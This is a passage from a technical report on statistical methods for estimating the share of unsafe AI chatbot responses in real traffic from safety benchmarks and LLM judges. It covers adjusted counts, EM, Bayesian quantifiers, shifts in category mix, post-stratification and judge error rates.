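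They also changed the method to set p to the average score on the benchmark instead of the share of unsafe labels. If the traffic matches the benchmark, the estimate should stay at p, and they prove that it does so only when p is the average score. This protects against a systematic bias in the scores when the traffic matches the benchmark, but it does little for the overconfident judge above, whose estimate stays at about 2.7%.

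Garg and colleagues prove that, under prior shift, the maximum likelihood estimate converges on the true rate if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix has an inverse. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives a similar result. Garg and colleagues also show that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a particular, coarse form of calibration.

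Calibration on the benchmark doesn't make the scores accurate probabilities in traffic, where the unsafe share is different. A calibrated judge can also be uninformative. One that scored every response 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on a half-unsafe benchmark but useless for estimating θ. Calibration on the benchmark also can't show whether the ratio f₁/f₀ is different in traffic.

The number of labels also limits calibration. Three more false alarms on the benchmark would have lowered the score of 0.978 to 0.972, low enough to make the estimate zero. Maximum likelihood therefore depends on a few false alarms, as the adjusted count does, unless the scores separate safe from unsafe responses better than the verdicts do.

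### How precision depends on the judge

For a large sample of n traffic responses, Tasche gives the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate as

θ² (1 − θ)² / (n × Var(η)),

where η is the true probability that a response with a given score is unsafe in traffic, and Var(η) is how much this probability varies between responses. A perfect judge makes η either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to θ(1 − θ)/n, the variance from labelling all n responses by hand. A useless judge gives every response the same η, so Var(η) is zero and the variance is infinite.

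Tasche calculated the resulting errors for 100 test items, 20% of which are expected to be positive. The AUC measures the quality of the scores as the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one.

| AUC | Standard deviation, matching averages | Standard deviation, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 10.8 points | 10.2 points |
| 0.92 | 6.4 points | 5.7 points |
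| 0.98 | 5.2 points | 4.6 points |

A better judge helps much more here than a better estimator. Forman argued that quantification can be practical even with a poor classifier. Under prior shift, such a classifier need not bias the estimate, but it still makes the estimate noisier.

In the three-band example, the formula gives a variance about a third as large as with verdicts alone, but it assumes unlimited labelled data. With 10 million traffic responses, the noise from sampling traffic is already only 0.006 percentage points, and nearly all the remaining noise comes from the benchmark.

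Vaz and colleagues derive a formula for that situation. When θ is small, the standard deviation of the estimate is approximately

σ₀ / ( √n₀ × (m₁ − m₀) ),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the scores among safe responses and n₀ is the number of safe responses on the benchmark. For the running example this gives 0.71 points with verdicts, 0.61 points with average scores and 0.25 points if the developer counts only scores above 0.9. The last figure looks much better, but it depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from a single safe response.

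### Which methods did best

LeQua is a series of public competitions for quantifiers. The two-class task in 2024 used Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative. Teams received 5,000 labelled reviews, 78% of them positive, and estimated the positive share in each of 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews. The organisers drew the true shares uniformly between 0 and 100%. A second task also changed the mix of products. In its labelled reviews, 90% were about books and 10% about electronics, but these proportions varied across the test samples. *An Overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2024) reports the following average errors for the organisers' own versions of the standard methods.

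| Method | Only label shares change | Product mix also changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel densities (KDEy) | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Maximum likelihood (EM) | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Histogram matching | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Adjusted count | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Raw count | 8.0 points | 8.3 points |
| Unadjusted average score | 10.2 points | 10.7 points |

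Correcting for the judge's errors mattered far more than which correction was used. The winning entry in the first task, by the competition's official measure of relative error, took the median of DyS estimates from several classifiers. Its lead over KDEy and EM on that measure was not statistically significant. EM had also been among the best methods in the 2022 competition.

The second task is closer to a safety benchmark with the wrong category mix, and both adjusted counts did worse on it than on the first. The organisers suspect that the change in products had only a weak effect, because the numerical features they supplied captured a review's sentiment more than its subject. The small losses in the table may therefore understate how much error a change of category mix can cause.

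Wider comparisons gave mostly similar results, but using scores does not always improve the estimate. Moreo and colleagues ranked six methods on 42 datasets of text, images and tables, with average ranks of 1.9 for their new kernel method, 2.2 for KDEy, 2.5 for EM and 4.1 for the adjusted count. *Enhancing Quantification through Meta-Learning* (Gomes and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 methods, but not EM, on 100 two-class datasets. DyS was the best single method, but the probabilistic adjusted count ranked below the ordinary one, the reverse of their order in LeQua's first task.

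Apart from LeQua's second task, these experiments create their test samples by changing only the label shares, so they show which method is best when prior shift holds. LeQua's organisers also gave teams 1,000 practice samples for tuning, with known shares and the same kind of shift. A developer with no labels from traffic can make practice samples only by resampling the benchmark.

### Estimates with a distribution over θ

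The estimators so far return a single number. A Bayesian quantifier returns a probability distribution over θ, starting from a prior distribution that describes what seemed plausible before seeing the data. If f₁ and f₀ are known, the result is

P(θ | scores) ∝ P(θ) × Π [ θ f₁(xᵢ) + (1 − θ) f₀(xᵢ) ],

where the product runs over the scores xᵢ of the traffic responses.

In practice, f₁ and f₀ are estimated from a limited benchmark. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) develops a Bayesian version of the adjusted count that treats the judge's error rates as unknown too. In the running example, it gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 1.6% if all values of θ and the error rates are considered equally plausible beforehand. With only 500 safe benchmark responses, the estimate remains this uncertain, which is not apparent from the single figure of 0.57%.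 The method also needs no clipping. If the benchmark had produced 13 false alarms instead of 10, the interval would be about 0.02% to 1.3%, whereas the clipped adjusted count would be 0%.

These intervals still assume that the judge's error rates are the same in traffic as on the benchmark. Ziegler and Czyż simulated a classifier whose accuracy differed on the unlabelled data, and found the typical error of several methods tolerable for differences of up to 0.05. But a difference of 0.05 can still be too large when unsafe responses are rare. If the judge's specificity were 0.93 in traffic instead of 0.98, the adjusted count would be 5.7% even if no response were unsafe.

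Moreo and colleagues extended the Bayesian approach to kernel methods and checked whether 95% intervals contained the true share 95% of the time. For individual class shares, coverage differed from 95% by an average of 4.4 percentage points for the Bayesian adjusted count, about 8 for their new kernel method and 11 for a Bayesian version of EM. However, the adjusted count had wider intervals and worse point estimates. Tuning interval width on held-out labelled data reduced the average gap to 3.3 points for the new kernel method and 6.0 for EM, but increased it to 7.1 for the adjusted count. These tests used simulated prior shift, so the gaps could be larger on real traffic. They excluded Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian relative of HDy from 2025, because it handles only two classes, but estimating an overall unsafe rate requires only two.

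### Unsafe rates below 1%

None of these comparisons reports separate results for rates below 1%, such as those measured in ChatGPT traffic. The lowest rate in the artificial-data experiment by Saerens and colleagues was 10%, which EM estimated as 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method as 18.1%. Gomes and colleagues varied the rate in steps of five percentage points, so they tested 0% and 5% but nothing in between.

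Only about one in 100 of LeQua's samples would have a positive share below 1%, which means at most two positive reviews in a sample of 250. The organisers called two-class quantification almost a "solved problem", but found the largest relative errors in samples where nearly all reviews had the same label.

The 2026 experiments come closest to testing very low rates. In one test, Moreo and colleagues drew class shares mostly from near 0 and 100%. For a two-class dataset, this would put a given class below 1% in about a third of the samples. The new kernel method did better than KDEy in this test, and the Bayesian methods benefited from a prior that favoured extreme shares. But the samples contained between 100 and 2,000 items, so at a rate of one in 10,000, most would contain no positive items.

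## When the category mix changes

Every estimator in the last two sections works only if unsafe responses in traffic resemble unsafe responses on the benchmark, and safe responses resemble safe ones. A change in the category mix usually breaks this condition because responses differ by subject. For example, an unsafe answer about self-harm reads differently from one about weapons, and a judge may catch one kind far more often than the other.

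### Why a new mix is usually not prior shift

The features of the benchmark's unsafe responses are a blend of the features in each category:

P(X | Y = 1) = Σ P(X | C = c, Y = 1) × P(C = c | Y = 1),

where the sum runs over the categories c. Each term multiplies what unsafe responses look like within a category by that category's share of all unsafe responses. Suppose unsafe responses within each category look exactly the same in the benchmark and in traffic. The blend still changes if the shares change, and by Bayes' rule the shares are

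P(C = c | Y = 1) = P(C = c) × P(Y = 1 | C = c) / P(Y = 1).

The category shares among the benchmark's unsafe responses depend on how many prompts its makers wrote for each category and how often the model fails on them. Both would match real use only by coincidence. The same derivation with Y = 0 applies to safe responses.

For a judge that gives only verdicts, overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities in each category, weighted by each category's share of the unsafe responses. Overall sensitivity can therefore differ between the benchmark and real traffic even if the judge's sensitivity within each category is the same in both.

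### An example with two categories

Suppose a benchmark has two categories, and the unsafe rate and the judge's error rates within each are the same in traffic.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark | 50% | 50% |
| Share of traffic | 10% | 90% |
| Unsafe rate | 40% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The benchmark's unsafe rate is 25%. The true rate in traffic is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 13%.

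On the benchmark, 80% of the unsafe responses belong to A, so the judge's pooled sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. In traffic only 31% of the unsafe responses belong to A, and the judge catches just 64% of them all. It flags 10.04% of traffic. The pooled adjusted count, which ignores categories, is then

(0.1004 − 0.02) / (0.86 + 0.98 − 1) = 9.6%.

This is slightly worse than the raw flagged share, and nothing about 9.6% looks suspicious.

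The size of the error in general, with unlimited data, is

estimate − θ = ( θ × Δs + (1 − θ) × Δf ) / J,

where Δs is the judge's sensitivity in traffic minus its sensitivity on the benchmark, Δf is the same difference for the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity), and J is Youden's J on the benchmark. Here Δf is zero and the formula gives −3.4 percentage points. When unsafe responses are rare, a change in sensitivity matters less in absolute terms, because it is multiplied by θ. A change in the false-alarm rate is not scaled down in this way.

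### When the pooled correction survives

The adjusted count still works under a new mix if the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every category, because changing the category weights then leaves the average of each rate unchanged. Each rate only needs to be constant across the categories whose shares change.

The method also works if each category makes up the same share of unsafe responses in the benchmark as in traffic, and the same share of safe responses. Suppose the benchmark's makers draw 500 unsafe and 500 safe responses at random from traffic. If unsafe responses are mostly about self-harm, the benchmark will contain far more self-harm than traffic does, but only because it contains more unsafe responses. This is still prior shift, even though the category mix differs. Makers who decide how many prompts to write about each subject have no reason to expect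 these shares to match those in traffic.

Finally, the changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in the formula above. A developer without labelled traffic can't tell whether this has happened.

### Experiments with Amazon reviews

González and colleagues measured how much such changes matter, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They dropped reviews shorter than 200 characters and those that no user had found useful. In most experiments, they counted four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression on word frequencies) on 5,000 reviews and estimated the positive share in test samples of 500. For each setting, they used ten training sets and 50 test samples per training set. Here, a positive review corresponds to an unsafe response, and a product type corresponds to a category.

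In the baseline experiment, only the share of positive reviews changed. When the training and test shares differed by 90 percentage points, in the direction that the paper counts as a shift of +0.9, the raw count was wrong by 47.8 points on average, the adjusted count by 5.2 and EM by 2.9. The adjusted count sometimes failed badly when 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the divisor J was below 0.05.

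The next experiment also changed the product mix. In each sample, the same share of book and electronics reviews was positive, so changing the product mix changed only what the reviews looked like. The table gives mean errors in percentage points for training sets that were half positive. Where the product changes, all the training reviews are about books and all the test reviews are about electronics.

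| Method | Nothing changes | Positive share falls to 25% | Product changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| Unadjusted average score | 0.9 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| Adjusted count | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 16.8 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Histogram matching (DyS) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| EM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

The four corrected methods handle a new positive share almost perfectly. When only the product changes, all four do worse than the two uncorrected ones. When both change, EM does best but is still off by 12 points.

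González and colleagues conclude that EM and the probabilistic adjusted count are preferable when both things change. That holds in most of their milder settings, but not in every extreme one. When the classifier was trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, again with a quarter of the test reviews positive, the raw count had the smallest error, at 2.9 points, and EM had the largest, at 13.3. The classifier's bias happened to offset the change in one direction but not the other, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which case applied.

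Partial changes in the mix caused much less error. When the share of books differed by 50 points between training and test and the positive share stayed at one half, EM's error was between 2.3 and 3.0 points. Most of those training sets contained some reviews of both products, so having the wrong proportions of each category seems to be a much smaller problem than missing a category entirely.

The next experiment is closest to the two-category example. In training, two-thirds of the positive reviews were about books and one-third about electronics. González and colleagues varied the positive share in the test samples from 25% to 75% by adding or removing only positive book reviews, so that none remained at 25%. The corrected methods all did worse than when positive reviews of both products rose and fell together. The two uncorrected methods did better, but by luck. They tend to overestimate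 at low positive shares, but here the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and this lowered their estimates.

González and colleagues call this a shift in hidden subclasses. They point out that it would be ordinary prior shift if the quantifier had access to the subclasses and treated each as a separate class. They also warn that no general method reliably identifies which kind of shift has occurred.

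The study's last experiment changed the definition of a positive review between training and test data. For example, the training labels might count two stars or more as positive while the test labels required five stars. Every method's error grew with the gap between the definitions, and a laxer definition in training led to overestimates. A small gap could make a biased method look better by offsetting its bias. No quantifier in the study was designed for this kind of shift, so a benchmark labelled under an old content policy needs new labels.

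These results come from a simple classifier that learned from the same reviews used to correct it. A large language model used as a judge may vary less between subjects. In LeQua's second task, where the labelled reviews included both products, errors rose only slightly. The experiments show that a change of category can ruin the correction, but they don't measure the size of the effect for safety judges.

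### Using the category shares of traffic

If a developer knows the category of every request, there are several ways to use it. The simplest is post-stratification, which multiplies the benchmark's unsafe rate in each category by that category's share of traffic:

θ = Σ Q(C = c) × P(Y = 1 | C = c).

In the example, this gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. The method doesn't require verdicts on traffic, so a developer can apply it before release by using the mix of requests to an earlier model.

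*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses post-stratification to estimate how common AI-generated pages are. It states two assumptions: the make-up of the target population is known, and the sampled pages in each group represent the rest of that group. For a safety benchmark, the second assumption means that a model fails as often on the benchmark's self-harm prompts as on real messages about self-harm. Benchmark makers who look for difficult prompts deliberately violate this assumption. The next section covers the evidence that prompts within a category differ.

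An unrepresentative sample can make an estimate badly wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality appeared to be 34% from users' ratings but was 83% after correction. Users mostly leave feedback when they are delighted or, more often, when something has gone wrong. Weighting by type of interaction can't fully fix this, because dissatisfied users are also over-represented within each type.

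The second remedy is to apply the adjusted count separately in each category and then take the weighted average. It assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each category carry over, but lets the unsafe rates differ. In the example, the judge flags 39.2% of traffic in A and 6.8% in B:

- Category A: (0.392 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 40%.
- Category B: (0.068 − 0.02) / 0.48 = 10%.

Weighting by traffic shares again gives 13%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an algorithm of this type. Within each group, it estimates the rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates inside chosen limits. It then weights the results by group size. One version assigns more human labels to groups that are large or have variable outcomes, with a minimum number for every group.

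A third approach treats each combination of category and label as its own class. With two categories, A and B, there are four classes: unsafe A, safe A, unsafe B and safe B. The method estimates all four shares of traffic at once and adds up the unsafe ones. It assumes that responses within each class look the same in the benchmark and in traffic, but it lets the class sizes change freely. If the categories are known exactly and the features are verdicts, this is the same calculation as correcting within each category, but it becomes useful when the categories are uncertain.

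Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call the general assumption sparse joint shift. The label and a few features may change together, as long as the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few features, stays the same. Their example is a company whose customers become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others. Prior shift is the special case in which features change only through the label. Under sparse joint shift, both P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can change (*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, 2023).

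Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can determine the new cell sizes if the remaining features distinguish the cells well enough. This means that the distributions of those features within each cell must be linearly independent, the same condition that lets a confusion matrix have an inverse. Users of the method don't have to specify which features shifted, but they must assume that only a few did. The guarantee fails if more than half may have shifted. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

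Another option keeps a single adjusted count but first reweights the benchmark to match traffic. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, describe this for networks, where labelled and unlabelled people may come from different parts of the network. Each labelled item gets a weight ρ, equal to how common its features are in the target data divided by how common they are in the labelled data. The judge's sensitivity in traffic is then

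Q(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = E[ρ × Ŷ | Y = 1] / E[ρ | Y = 1],

where both averages run over the unsafe benchmark responses. If ρ depends only on the category, it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B. The reweighted sensitivity is 0.64, the true value in traffic, and the adjusted count rises from 9.6% to 13%. The formula assumes covariate shift, which here means that each category's unsafe rate carries over.

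### When unsafe rates within a category also change

All these remedies give 13% in the example because the unsafe rates within A and B are the same in the benchmark and in traffic. Suppose instead that real users ask much easier questions about B than those in the benchmark, so that B's unsafe rate in traffic is 1% instead of 10%. The true overall rate is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%.

| Method | What carries over from the benchmark | B's rate is 10% | B's rate is 1% |
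|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | 13% | 4.9% |
| Pooled adjusted count | Overall sensitivity and specificity | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Post-stratification | Unsafe rate in each category | 13% | 13% |
| Adjusted count on a reweighted benchmark | Unsafe rate and judge's error rates in each category | 13% | 6.7% |
| Correction within each category | Judge's error rates in each category | 13% | 4.9% |

Post-stratification can't detect the change, because it uses nothing from traffic except the category shares. The reweighted count falls most of the way to the true rate because there are fewer flags, but its estimate of the judge's sensitivity still relies on the old unsafe rates. Correcting within each category gives the exact rate. In B, the judge now flags 2.48%, so the estimated unsafe rate is (0.0248 − 0.02) / 0.48 = 1%.

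The pooled count is also right to one decimal place, by coincidence. Because B has fewer failures, category A accounts for 82% of the unsafe responses in traffic, close to its 80% on the benchmark. With both changes, prior shift nearly holds again.

Correcting within each category requires separate error rates for each one, so each rate is estimated from fewer labels. On a benchmark of 1,000 responses with these proportions, only 50 are unsafe responses in B. In the original example, where the truth is 13%, sampling error in the benchmark gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 1.7 points. The pooled count has a standard error of about 0.6 points but is 3.4 points too low. Correction by category is clearly better here, but it might not be with ten categories and the same 1,000 labels. In that case, a developer could merge categories in which the judge performs similarly.

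The method also makes the main assumption of the adjusted count within each category. If easier questions about B also make unsafe answers harder to recognise, 0.50 is the wrong sensitivity and the estimate will be wrong.

### Errors in assigning categories

Real messages arrive without categories, so a classifier has to assign them, and classifiers disagree. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations from people who used a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models. They ran two toxicity detectors on the users' messages. One flagged 8.1% of the messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Manual checks suggested that most messages flagged by just one detector were toxic, and therefore that each detector missed many toxic messages.

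Suppose that in the first version of the example, a topic classifier puts 5% of A's requests into B and 5% of B's into A, regardless of whether the responses are safe. Because B is much larger than A in traffic, A's share appears to be 14% instead of 10%. Nearly a third of the traffic assigned to A belongs to B, compared with 5% on the benchmark. If the developer uses the classifier's categories for both sets, post-stratification gives 15.3% and correction within categories gives 11.7%, while the true rate is 13%.

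The developer can correct the category shares in the same way as the unsafe rate. The classifier puts 14% of traffic into A, including 95% of A's requests and 5% of B's, so A's true share is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%. Post-stratifying with this share and the benchmark makers' own categories brings the estimate back to 13%. Estimating the shares of the four cells jointly, using a four-by-four confusion matrix with one row for each pair of assigned category and verdict, also gives 13%. Both calculations assume that the topic classifier makes the same errors in traffic as on the benchmark.

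These errors matter most for rare subjects. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.05% of WildChat for self-harm. A topic classifier that wrongly put 1% of all other messages in that category would make self-harm look about 20 times as common as it is.

### Harmless requests that the benchmark lacks

Many safety benchmarks contain only sensitive prompts, while most real requests are ordinary. In WildChat, about 90% of users' messages were flagged by neither tool. A benchmark without ordinary requests can't be used to estimate the unsafe rate or the judge's errors on them, so none of the remedies above can be completed.

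Suppose A and B together make up 2% of traffic, in the same one-to-nine ratio as before, and the other 98% is harmless requests that the benchmark lacks. The model never answers the harmless requests unsafely, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of those answers. The true unsafe rate is 2% × 13% = 0.26%, and the judge flags about 0.30% of traffic. The pooled adjusted count is (0.003 − 0.02) / 0.84, or about −2%, which clipping turns into zero. The estimate is too low because it subtracts the benchmark's 2% false-alarm rate, which was measured on safe answers to sensitive prompts and is 20 times the rate on harmless requests.

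Survey statisticians face the same problem when a sample misses part of the population. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) combines the adjusted count with weighting by age, sex and race or region to estimate how many people had antibodies to the virus. People under 20 made up 4% of one sample of New York hospital patients but 23% of the city's population. In four of the sample's five collection rounds, at least one demographic group had no patients.

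They compared two ways of handling such gaps. The first leaves out the missing groups and estimates the rate for everyone else. In a simulation with 80 groups, some of which were almost always missing, this usually gave estimates that were moderately too low. The second predicts the missing groups' rates with a regression fitted to the groups in the sample. Its estimates were mostly unbiased in the same simulation, but in a simpler one they could be badly wrong when the regression omitted an important variable.

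Failure rates on questions about weapons and self-harm are a poor basis for predicting failure rates on recipes or spreadsheets, so the regression makes less sense here than for a missing age group, where neighbouring ages are informative. Leaving harmless requests out is at least honest if the developer says so. In the example, this gives a contribution of 0.26% of traffic from A and B and an unknown contribution from the rest. The share of the rest that the judge flags can put an upper limit on the unknown part. If the judge catches at least half of the unsafe responses to ordinary requests and flags 0.1% of all responses to them, then at most 0.2% of those responses are unsafe, and the total is between 0.26% and about 0.46%. It is better to add a random sample of ordinary requests to the benchmark and label the responses. Most will be safe, but they will show how often the judge raises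 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### Reweighting a real safety benchmark

Yu and colleagues applied post-stratification to published results. They took each model's refusal rates on AIR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, and counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a failure. They then multiplied the failure rate in each category by the share of WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged for that category. The shares were 5.93% for sexual content, 0.79% for violence, 0.14% for hate and 0.05% for self-harm. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are only of historical interest.

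| Model | Failures on sexual content | Failures on violence | Sexual content, weighted | Violence, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.4% | 15.2% | 1.15% | 0.12% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 19.8% | 20.7% | 1.17% | 0.16% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.2% | 17.2% | 1.85% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 51.1% | 2.97% | 0.40% |

On the benchmark, sexual and violent content look about equally serious for most of these models. After weighting, unsafe sexual content is roughly 7 to 13 times as common as unsafe violent content.

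Yu and colleagues describe the reweighting as preserving the ranking of models. It always does within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking on totals can change. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 (85% against 83%). When the weighted failures are added up, Opus does worse, with a total of about 2.0% against 1.4% for Llama 3, because sexual content dominates the total. But *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test, for 15 models, and found that the scores changed but the order did not.

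The calculation assumes that, within each category, a model fails as often on real messages as on AIR-Bench's prompts. AIR-Bench's prompts are requests that a model ought to refuse, while a flagged message in WildChat may be a passage of fiction that it can safely continue. The calculation also leaves out unsafe responses to messages that the moderation tool didn't flag.

The category shares are uncertain too. WildChat's users were anonymous, which Zhao and colleagues think may have attracted people with more toxic requests. In ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations, the same tool flagged 0.08% for sexual content and 0.06% for violence. With those shares, Claude 3 Haiku's weighted rates would be about 0.016% and 0.009%. The rate for sexual content would be 74 times lower than with WildChat's shares, and the tenfold gap between the categories would shrink to less than twofold.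 Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and say they aren't aiming for precise estimates. Their broader point is that even rough category shares can change how a benchmark result looks, and this holds with either dataset.

WildChat also includes the chatbot's replies, which allows a crude check. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies in about 71% of the conversations. Adding up each version's weighted failures predicts unsafe rates of 3.3% and 3.8%, while the moderation tool flagged 5.2% of all the chatbot's replies. These figures are of the same order of magnitude, but a flagged reply isn't the same as a failure to refuse, and the sums count some messages in more than one category.

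Yu and colleagues, who surveyed 210 safety benchmarks, suggest that benchmark makers either sample prompts in proportion to real use or report reweighted rates next to the raw ones. The calculation illustrates this recommendation. Reweighting is possible only if a benchmark publishes its results by category, and HarmBench, for example, reports a single rate of successful attacks across very different kinds of harm. The survey also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates, 68% used single exchanges instead of longer conversations, and only 34% documented their blind spots.

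A newer example in the same paper, on American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, multiplies each 2026 model's shortcomings by the estimated number of such conversations and the severity of the situation. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the required standard in 12.5% of responses. The difference comes from the number of users, since the calculation gives OpenAI's product 59% of the teenagers and Anthropic's 3%. Per conversation, the burden was higher for Claude Sonnet 5. The category shares come from a health survey of teenagers, so the calculation also depends on teenagers raising each problem with a chatbot in proportion to how common it is in their lives.

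## Why unsafe responses in a benchmark may not resemble those in traffic

Correcting within each category still assumes that the judge rates responses with the same label similarly in the benchmark and in traffic. How plausible this is depends on where the responses and their labels come from.

### Whether the label produces the text

Prior shift is a natural assumption when the class causes the features. A disease causes symptoms, so if it becomes twice as common, there will be twice as many patients, but each will probably have the same symptoms as before. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes more generally that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Its example is handwriting recognition, where a person's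 intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. If people start writing more 7s, the distribution of images for each digit, P(X | Y), should stay the same. Many classifiers, like those that recognize handwritten digits, predict causes from effects, according to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019).

If the features cause the label instead, the mechanism is P(Y | X), which should stay the same when the data changes. This case is called covariate shift.

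An unsafe label is a reader's judgement of a finished text, so it has no influence on the text, whereas a disease causes its symptoms. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, call such labels extrinsic, in contrast to intrinsic labels, such as the author's identity, which exist before the text and shape it. One of their examples of an extrinsic label is hate speech, which people can only identify by reading. They argue that trained annotators will probably give the same text the same label wherever it comes from, so P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the text, should be stable. They see no reason why P(X | Y), the probability of a text given its label, should be stable too, so they expect the adjusted count and related methods to fail on extrinsic labels. They propose averaging the probabilities from a well-calibrated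 classifier instead.

The distinction is less clear for AI models than for annotated news articles. A model may in effect settle on complying or refusing before it writes most of its answer, much as a blogger may choose an opinion before writing a post, which would make compliance an intrinsic label. But whether compliance is unsafe depends on the request, which influences both the text and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues assume there is no such common cause. They also cite earlier work on cases where both the frequency of the cause and the mechanism change, including data selected by its effects. Safety benchmarks are often selected this way, because their makers choose the requests and keep those that led to failures.

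Card and Smith's argument doesn't support every method that applies a label probability from the benchmark to traffic. P(Y | X) is stable when X is the text of a response, since an annotator would call a pancake recipe safe in either place. But when X is only the judge's verdict, P(Y | X) is an average over many kinds of text, and it changes with their proportions. In the running example, 9.3% of the responses that the judge passed on the benchmark were unsafe, and applying that figure to traffic gave an estimate of 11.5%. The annotator's consistency doesn't imply that 9.3% of the recipes that the judge passes in traffic are unsafe.

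Prior shift can still hold for extrinsic labels if the benchmark's makers draw its unsafe responses at random from the unsafe responses in traffic, and its safe responses at random from the safe ones, but few makers do this.

### How closely the error rates must match

A defender of the adjusted count can reply that only the judge's sensitivity and specificity need to carry over, but this leaves open how closely they must match. Write se and sp for the two rates on the benchmark, and se′ and sp′ for the same rates in traffic. The error formula from the two-category example then becomes

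estimate − θ = [ θ (se′ − se) + (1 − θ)(sp − sp′) ] / J.

The table applies it to the judge in the running example at a true unsafe rate of 0.1%. On the benchmark, this judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.

| Judge's error rates in traffic | Adjusted count |
|---|---|
| Same as on the benchmark | 0.10% |
| Sensitivity is 0.45 | 0.05% |
| Specificity is 0.97 | 1.24% |
| Specificity is 0.99 | −1.04% |

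If sensitivity is half as high in traffic as on the benchmark, the estimate halves. If specificity is one percentage point lower in traffic, the estimate is 12 times as large. If specificity is one point higher, the estimate is negative and clipping sets it to zero.

A change in the judge's sensitivity causes a limited relative error in the estimate, however low the true rate θ is. For this judge, the estimate can at worst fall to about zero or rise by 11%. The relative error from a change in specificity has no such limit and grows as θ falls. When θ is 0.1%, a drop in specificity of 0.09 percentage points doubles the estimate. When θ is 0.01%, about one extra false alarm per 11,000 safe responses doubles it.

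When unsafe responses are rare, it matters much more whether safe responses look alike in the benchmark and in traffic than whether unsafe ones do. The reply works only if the judge treats safe responses almost identically in both.

### Judges that grade one model better than another

The labelled responses in a benchmark often come from an older model than the one now in service. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates on one model's answers carry over to another's. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Two larger models then judged whether the reasoning in each answer, shown without the final letter, led to the correct option. The table shows the judges' error rates on the biology questions.

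| Judge | Model graded | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 74.6% | 34.8% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 98.8% | 39.5% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 74.6% | 43.5% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 97.5% | 55.3% | 0.53 |

Both judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three-quarters of Gemma 3's. Fiedler then measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct the results for both models, as a developer might if they couldn't afford to label a new model's answers.

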